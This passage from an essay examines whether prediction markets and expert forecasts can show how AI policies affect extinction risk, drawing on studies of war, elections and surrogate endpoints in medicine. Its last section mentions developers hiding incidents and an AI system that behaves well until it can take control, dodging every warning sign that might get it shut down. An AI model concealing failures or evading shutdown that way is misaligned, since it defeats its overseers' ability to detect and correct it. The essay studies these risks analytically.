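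For AI policy, the harder problem is finding people who know anything about each combination of conditions. An automated trader will quote the chance of disaster given a flagged system, a pause, a new president and good relations with China, even if nobody has thought about that combination. The quote then reflects only the sponsor's starting assumptions and any bets on broader questions.

### War in Iraq

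An economist can look for moments when the chance of a policy changes and see how other prices respond, instead of listing the confounders. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003) did this in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* They used a contract that paid $10 if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by a given date, and treated its price as the chance of war. They compared its movements with those of oil and share prices from September 2002 to February 2003, shortly before the American invasion.

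When the chance of war rose by 10 percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1.5%. Leigh and colleagues multiplied these changes by ten to estimate the full effect of war as a $10 rise in oil and a 15% fall in shares. This was a long extrapolation, since the June contract traded only between 37% and 80%.

The estimated effect on shares also depended on the method. Day-to-day changes implied a fall of 3.5%, which could easily have been chance, while changes over five days implied 14.5%. Comparing price levels instead of changes implied 26%. Leigh and colleagues thought the contract's price responded to news more slowly than share prices did, which would make the day-to-day figure too small. Only about $78,000 had changed hands in the June contract.

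They adjusted for one obvious confounder, a crisis in Venezuela's oil industry, by including the yield on bonds from its state oil company. But they suspected that geopolitical news was moving both the war contract and the oil price. They therefore claimed that events that raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points also caused oil to rise by about $1, which is different from estimating the effect of deciding to invade. For example, a report that Iraq was about to use chemical weapons could have raised the chance of war and lowered share prices even if the United States had then stayed out.

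Rigobon and Sack, in *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets*, used a different method, which relies on war news moving prices more at some times than at others. They too found that a higher risk of war reduced share prices and raised oil prices. Their method helps to separate the effects of war news from those of ordinary economic news, but it can't separate the effects of the decision to fight from those of the threat that prompted it.

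Estimating the effect of an AI pause has the same problem, because news of an escaped AI system would raise the market prices of both a pause and a disaster.

The prices also show only what traders expected. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) report in *Using Markets to Inform Policy* that the pattern continued after the original study, but that the war's immediate consequences were better than traders had expected.

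The Iraq study's use of options is still worth copying. Leigh and colleagues used these contracts, which pay out at different levels of the S&P 500, to estimate the whole range of war's possible effects. They found a 70% chance that war would cut share prices by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a cut between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of a larger one. Markets on several AI death tolls could in principle show whether traders expected a law to prevent small accidents or only the largest disasters.

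### Close elections

A better design needs news that changes the chance of a policy but gives no other information about the outcome. In *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) used news from 2 November 2004, the day of the US presidential election between George W. Bush and John Kerry. At about 3 p.m., flawed exit polls pointing to a Kerry victory leaked. Bush's chances of re-election on the prediction market fell from 55% to 30%, and the S&P 500 fell by nearly 1%. As officials counted the votes that night, Bush's chances rose to 95% and shares gained about 1.5%.

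A rise of 1.5% for a 65-point change in probability implies a difference of about 1.5 / 0.65 = 2.3% between the two presidents. Snowberg and colleagues used all the price changes from noon until six the next morning and estimated the difference at 1.5% to 2%. The result is credible because little else happened that night, and the economy didn't suddenly weaken when the exit polls leaked and then recover by midnight.

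They then repeated the analysis with prices from the seventeen months before the election. The ranges below come from measuring changes over shorter and longer periods.

| Apparent effect of Bush winning | Election night | During the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +1.5% to +2.1% | +8.7% to +24.3% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology shares) | +1.7% to +2.4% | +14.3% to +29.9% |
| Crude oil, per barrel | +$1.11 to +$1.71 | +$0.39 to −$12.55 |

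The campaign figures for shares are several times too large, probably because a strong economy helped both share prices and the sitting president. The oil figures for the longer periods have the wrong sign, because cheap oil helped Bush's chances. Traders had real money at stake throughout, so this is good evidence that confounding can outweigh a policy's effect even in busy markets.

Snowberg and colleagues found similar effects in the 2000 election. Across presidential elections since 1880, a Republican victory raised share prices by 2–3%. They caution that the estimates for 2000 and 2004 apply to those candidates and can't show which of the candidates' policies mattered.

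### An AI law decided by one vote

A vote on a single AI law would at least isolate one policy. Suppose a bill would require the pause from the earlier example, and traders give it a 50% chance of passing. The deciding senator then falls ill, and the chance drops to 5%. If a contract on an AI disaster rises by 1.5 cents in the next hour, the estimated effect of the law is

−1.5 / 0.45 ≈ −3.3 percentage points,

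which is about right.

The estimate depends on why the bill's chance of passing changed. Suppose the senator instead decides to support the bill after a secret briefing, and its chance of passing rises to 95%. If traders infer from her decision that the chance of AI being dangerous has risen from 30% to 45%, the extra danger offsets the law's benefit, so the disaster contract's price barely moves and the law appears to have no effect. A change caused by illness, a procedural ruling or a disputed vote count would be much more useful for estimating the law's effect than one caused by a senator changing her mind.

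Even the right kind of news would help only if the disaster market reacted to it. On election night in 2004, Snowberg and colleagues could compare more than $3.5 million of trading on the candidates with the prices of heavily traded share futures. Manifold's markets on AI disasters are small and might not respond to a Senate vote for days. The price change could also be tiny. If a law would cut a 1% risk by a tenth, a 45-point change in the law's chance of passing would move the disaster price by less than a twentieth of a cent.

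AI companies' share prices would react to a policy within seconds, but they reflect expected profits, so they might fall just as far after a useless and expensive law as after one that prevented a catastrophe. Because of the collection problem, no traded price would show a policy's effect on the risk of extinction.

### How strong would the confounding have to be?

If we can't remove the bias, we can ask how large it would need to be to explain the whole effect. Statisticians used this approach in the 1950s to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a hidden trait that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

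Let R be the price of a disaster with the policy divided by its price without the policy. Suppose the policy does nothing, and the whole gap arises because governments adopt it more often when AI is dangerous. Dangerous AI must then be at least R times as common in the worlds with the policy. By Bayes' rule, this means that

P(B|dangerous) / P(not B|dangerous) ≥ R × P(B) / P(not B).

An ordinary market on whether the policy will be adopted gives P(B). In the pause example, R is about 1.8 and P(B) is 25%, so the gap could exist without the pause having any effect only if governments paused at least 38% of the time when AI was dangerous. The table gives this minimum for other market prices.

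| Ratio of disaster prices, R | Policy has a 5% chance overall | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 33% | 60% |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 21% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 | 34% | 77% | 91% |

Modest confounding can explain a large gap in forecast risk when a policy is unlikely to be adopted. For example, a policy might have a 5% chance of being adopted, and disaster might look twice as likely with it as without it. The policy could still be harmless if governments would adopt it 10% of the time when AI is dangerous, and few people could rule that out. A tenfold gap for a policy with a 50% chance of being adopted is much harder to explain away, because governments would have to adopt it at least 91% of the time when AI is dangerous. Someone who thinks governments are too slow or divided to do that should suspect that the policy does harm.

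The same reasoning gives limits on the effect itself. Let k be the factor by which a pause multiplies the risk, and assume it is the same for dangerous and safe AI. Then

k ≥ R × [P(B) / P(not B)] / [P(B|dangerous) / P(not B|dangerous)].

Someone who is sure that governments would pause at most 60% of the time when AI is dangerous can conclude that k is at least 0.4, so the pause can remove at most 60% of the risk. If she is also sure that danger doesn't make a pause less likely, k can be at most R, or 1.8. The true value in the example, 0.5, lies within these limits. But they range from a 60% reduction in risk to an increase of about 80%, so she still doesn't know whether to support a pause.

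The argument worked for smoking because smokers had a much higher rate of lung cancer than non-smokers, and nobody could find a hidden trait common enough among smokers to explain the difference. With an AI pause, the suspected hidden trait is danger from AI, which is the main reason anyone would want a pause.

### Asking people for the effect

Forecasters can also estimate a policy's effect without a market. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that policymakers have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show whether a decision would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions. These questions help only if the answers describe what the decision would cause.

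The Forecasting Research Institute tried such questions in a 2025 study of biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's answers were:

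| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards would stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a law would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase in risk that the experts expected from AI.

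Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. In a follow-up test, the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The 1.5% figure is useful for prediction but probably doesn't measure the effect of passing the test. A high score suggests that AI is good at biology in general. If a developer trained a model only to pass this test, few experts would expect the risk to rise fivefold.

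The estimate for the safeguards is closer to a causal one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts had to assume that AI already had the dangerous capability before they considered the safeguards. This holds the most important confounder fixed, much as the adjustment formula does. But a screening law might still follow a narrowly avoided epidemic, or come from a competent government that also stockpiled vaccines. Some experts may have allowed for this and others may not have. A clearer question would specify why the law is or isn't in force, for example because a court upheld it or struck it down on a technicality.

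Researchers can also build the estimate from explicit steps, such as how many people could make a virus and how many of them would try. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for attackers acting alone, and finds that a specified gain in AI capability would raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%. The effect of changing one step while holding the others fixed is a clear causal question. Readers can also challenge each step separately, although the estimate is no more reliable than its least reliable step.

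### Can anyone score a causal forecast?

We will see 2028 either with the safeguards or without them, so nobody can check the difference directly. Even one of the two numbers would take far too long to check. If the true yearly risk were 1.25%, we would need about 500 years of data, on average, to favour that figure over 0.4% by 20 to 1.

A randomised trial can test part of the causal chain much sooner. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial by Active Site, a non-profit. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, and randomly chose which novices could use AI models as well as the internet.

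| Completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the groups could easily have been chance, so the trial found no clear benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, though newer models may help more. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. They misjudged its causal effect, and the error became visible within months. Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

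The forecasters changed their estimates of the risk of an epidemic only slightly after seeing the result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said that if a later trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without it, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

A similar trial could test a safeguard by giving some novices a protected model and others an unprotected one. The results could be used to score forecasts of how much the safeguard hinders novices in the laboratory. The estimated effect on epidemics also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and whether a virus they made would spread, and the trial wouldn't test forecasts of either.

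## If a policy makes a precursor less likely, does it make extinction less likely?

Even if a lottery or a court ruling revealed exactly how much an AI law reduces the chance of a serious AI incident, we still wouldn't know whether the law reduces the chance of extinction. A market has to be about something people will be alive to settle, so the incident is only a surrogate outcome, which means it is measured in place of extinction.

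Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. A trial that waits for patients to die can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate instead, such as tumour size or blood pressure. They have learned from experience that a treatment can improve the surrogate and still increase deaths.

### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome. It has to help predict the true outcome. Also, once we know what happened to the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received must tell us nothing more about her risk. For a precursor A and a policy B, this means that

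P(E|A, do(B)) = P(E|A, do(not B))

P(E|not A, do(B)) = P(E|not A, do(not B)).

The policy may change how often the precursor happens, but not how dangerous the world is once we know whether it happened.

Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, which researchers hoped to judge by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. Under his criterion, screening must not change the death rate among women with an advanced cancer, or among women without one. This makes "advanced" hard to define, because the definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are rarely fatal, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they went for screening.

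Defining an AI incident poses a similar problem. If a contract counts only incidents that kill people, much of the extinction risk may lie in scenarios where no such incident happens first. If it counts every malfunction, a policy could make the typical incident more serious without changing the number of incidents.

A surrogate can also work for one treatment but not for another. Prentice notes that smoking histories might be a good way to compare educational programmes to prevent lung cancer, but would be useless for testing a drug that prevents it. Similarly, a precursor that works for judging a licensing law may not work for judging a pause.

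### The surrogate paradox

Patients who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are much more likely to die than those who don't. Three drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and American regulators approved them for severe cases before anyone had tested whether the drugs saved lives. More than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, according to Fleming and DeMets in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*.

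The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly gave patients either a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate was already known to respond. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, the results after an average of ten months were:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

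The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, without knowing how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. A 2026 review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accepts the result for patients like those in the trial but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions. A surrogate's failure in one setting is therefore weak evidence about whether it would fail in another.

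*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) named this kind of result the surrogate paradox. It showed that a treatment can harm patients overall even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate helps patients on average. *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes a version in which the surrogate and the outcome are only correlated. The heart trial is safer to treat as an example of that version, because it didn't establish that the irregular beats caused the deaths.

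Fleming and DeMets think the most important reason for such failures is that treatments have unintended effects that bypass the surrogate. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial, simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol therefore predicted fewer total deaths for simvastatin, but not for the earlier treatments taken together.

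### Fewer incidents, more risk

Now suppose an AI policy cuts the chance of a visible incident from 10% to 4%. Extinction has a 10% chance after an incident, with or without the policy. Without an incident it has a 2% chance, but the policy raises this to 3% because people notice fewer problems and so fix fewer of them. These numbers are invented, and they are causal figures, so confounding plays no part. The risk of extinction is

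0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.8% without the policy

0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 3% ≈ 3.3% with it.

The policy would be a mistake even if a market measured the fall in incidents perfectly. Someone who assumed that the extinction risk in worlds without an incident stayed at 2% would estimate the overall risk with the policy at 2.3%, and so would support it.

The result depends on what happens in the worlds where the policy prevents an incident. These make up 6% of all worlds, and each had a 10% risk of extinction. If the policy only hides the incident and leaves that risk where it was, the quiet worlds as a group become riskier, because they now include some dangerous ones. Their average risk rises to

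(0.90 × 2% + 0.06 × 10%) / 0.96 = 2.5%.

The same fall in incidents is therefore compatible with three quite different policies:

| What the policy does | Extinction if no incident | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the incidents and the extra danger behind them | 2% | 2.3% |
| Hides the incidents and changes nothing else | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Hides the incidents, so people also miss the chance to fix problems | 3% | 3.3% |

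A rule requiring developers to test their systems more thoroughly before release might belong in the top row. Fines for every embarrassing failure might belong in the bottom row, if developers responded by training their systems to avoid the failures that customers notice.

### When the inference is safe

Write a for the chance of the precursor, h for the chance of extinction if it happens and l for the chance if it doesn't. With a subscript of 0 for no policy and 1 for the policy, the change in the risk of extinction is

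(a₁ − a₀)(h₀ − l₀) + a₁(h₁ − h₀) + (1 − a₁)(l₁ − l₀).

Here, that is −0.48 + 0 + 0.96 = +0.48 percentage points. The rise in l matters so much because it applies to the 96% of worlds with no incident. For any rare precursor, a small rise in the risk in worlds without it can outweigh a large fall in the precursor's probability.

Prentice's criterion makes the last two terms zero. That is a very strict requirement, and a guide to trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, considers his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. To know only that a policy reduces the risk, we can manage with less. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of conditions that rule out the paradox. For a precursor of extinction, they become:

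- Extinction is more likely if the precursor happens than if it doesn't.
- The policy makes the precursor less likely.
- The policy doesn't make extinction more likely among worlds with the precursor, or among worlds without it.

A policy can violate the last condition and still reduce the risk of extinction. The policy in the example would do so as long as l stayed below 2.5%. But someone would need to know l precisely enough to tell whether it is below that threshold, and a market can directly show only whether the policy makes the precursor less likely.

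Medical researchers can sometimes do better, because they have data on patients who eventually recovered or died. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that they can test with such data. Forecasters will never have comparable data on extinction, so they have to justify the last condition with an argument about how the policy works. A high value of information doesn't help here, because a precursor can be very informative about extinction until a policy changes the connection between them.

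### Incidents, milestones and disasters

I think incidents are the weakest of the usual precursors for judging a policy. They may not even raise the risk of extinction, because an incident can serve as a warning and prompt a useful response. They are also one of the main ways people discover what is wrong with AI systems, so a policy that reduces incidents may also reduce learning. Incidents are more useful for judging a policy when there is a clear reason to expect it to remove the underlying fault, as with better methods for keeping AI systems under control.

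A policy can also change which incidents happen. Suppose a law moves advanced AI work from companies to a military programme. Assume that at most one incident occurs:

| | Chance without the law | Chance with the law | Extinction if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company incident | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| Military incident | 1% | 3% | 20% |
| No incident | 90% | 95% | 2% |

The law halves the chance of an incident, from 10% to 5%, but raises the risk of extinction from 2.1% to 2.5%. Prentice discusses a similar problem in cancer trials, where the disease may return in different parts of the body under different treatments. He suggests recording the kind of recurrence as well as whether one happened. Separate contracts on company and military incidents would reveal the problem here, if the military disclosed its incidents.

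Capability milestones have a clearer connection to danger, since an AI system has to be very capable to threaten everyone. But a policy can easily affect the risk without affecting the milestone. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will match human researchers by 2035, and extinction has a 4% chance if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 2.8%. The government is choosing between a pause and a research programme on AI safety:

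| | Chance of the milestone | Extinction with it | Extinction without it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 4% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Pause, as hoped | 40% | 4% | 1% | 2.2% |
| Pause that moves work into secret projects | 40% | 4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Safety research | 60% | 2% | 1% | 1.6% |

A pause in AI development would lower a market's probability for an AI milestone whether or not it reduced the risk of extinction, and safety research would not lower that probability even if it helped. Milestones are therefore poor for comparing policies that slow AI with policies that make it safer. Milestone markets also have deadlines, and a policy that only delayed a milestone past its deadline, until 2036, might leave the risk of extinction by 2100 almost unchanged.

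Mass-casualty disasters come closest to meeting the conditions. If C is a disaster that extinction would necessarily include, such as ten million deaths, then P(E|not C) is always zero. A fall in P(C) can then be misleading only if the policy also changes P(E|C). For example, a law against AI-designed viruses might cut the chance of ten million deaths from 10% to 6% but leave a 1% risk of an AI takeover that kills everyone. P(E|C) would rise from 10% to about 17%, and the risk of extinction would stay at 1%.

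When the precursor is a larger disaster, a policy has less room to make it less likely without also making extinction less likely. Suppose disaster C has a 4% chance and half of such disasters would end in extinction, so the chance of extinction, P(E), is 2%. A policy that cuts P(C) below 2% must then reduce the risk of extinction, because P(E) can't exceed P(C). An incident or milestone gives that guarantee only if extinction requires it.

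However, the guarantee applies to the probability of C, which may differ from its market price. In this example, traders who value only the worlds they survive would price C at 0.02 / 0.98, or about 2 cents. Suppose a shelter programme left the probability of C at 4% but halved the share of such disasters that kill everyone. The price would rise to 0.03 / 0.99, or about 3 cents, even though the risk of extinction had halved. Surveys avoid this problem, so they may be better than markets for the largest disasters.

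### Hiding and relabelling

Once the market price of a precursor guides policy, people have a reason to change the precursor directly. Suppose a pause would cost an AI company $1 billion, and a public incident would raise the chance of a pause by 10 percentage points. Keeping the incident quiet is worth up to $100 million to the company, even if it holds no contracts in the market.

Economists have studied related incentives. Chen, Gao and colleagues consider traders who distort a price because they have a stake in the decision (*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*). Ottaviani and Sørensen model companies whose prediction markets give people a reason to change the outcome (*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, 2007). Chakraborty and Das warn that running a market can change the incentives of the people who produce the outcome (*Trading On A Rigged Game*).

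Changing the outcome is the harder problem for AI precursors because more trading doesn't correct it. If traders know that a company will hide six out of ten incidents, they will correctly lower the price of a contract on reported incidents. The price then accurately forecasts reported incidents but no longer indicates how often AI systems fail.

A company might be able to keep a precursor from being recorded without hiding anything. It could have an employee approve thousands of AI decisions a day without reading them. Later failures would then look like human error, which market creators have been reluctant to count. A developer worried about a contract on whether a power-seeking system will be shut down could retrain the system instead and say that no system had been shut down.

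People who want stricter rules have the opposite incentive, to describe an ordinary software failure as an AI incident. An honest reporting law can also raise the price. Suppose such a law raises the chance of a visible incident from 10% to 15%, but helps people fix problems sooner, so that the chance of extinction is 7% after an incident and 1% without one. A government that judged the law by the number of incidents would repeal it, even though the law reduces the overall risk of extinction from 2.8% to 1.9%.

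### Using several precursors

One reply is to track varied precursors, since hiding several things is harder than hiding one. A government could follow reported incidents, insurance claims, surprise inspection results and anonymous reports from employees. If reported incidents fell sharply while inspectors kept finding the same faults, officials would have reason to suspect that companies were hiding incidents.

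Some research in statistics supports this. Luo, Cai and Geng (2019), in *Criteria for Multiple Surrogates*, point out that a treatment often affects the true outcome through several paths, so no single surrogate can capture its whole effect. They derive conditions under which several surrogates together show whether the treatment helps. Some of these conditions apply Prentice's requirement to the whole set, so that once we know all the surrogates, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. A government would have to be confident that its list of precursors missed no important path from the policy to extinction, including paths nobody had thought of.

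Protection against gaming also depends on how independent the sources are. If a company has a 50% chance of hiding a fault from each of three independent sources, it has a 12.5% chance of hiding it from all three. If all three rely on the company's own records, the company can hide the fault from all of them by deleting those records, and its chance of doing so could still be 50%. Surprise inspections by people with their own access to the systems would therefore add more protection than another contract on reported incidents.

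A longer list also makes it easier for officials to choose the precursor that supports the policy they already prefer. They could agree on weights in advance, but the right weights depend on how strongly each precursor is linked to extinction, which is what people disagree about.

I think the reply is persuasive about companies, because they have limited control over inspectors and former employees. It is much less persuasive about an AI system that behaves well until it can take control, because that system would try to avoid every precursor on the list that might lead people to shut it down.
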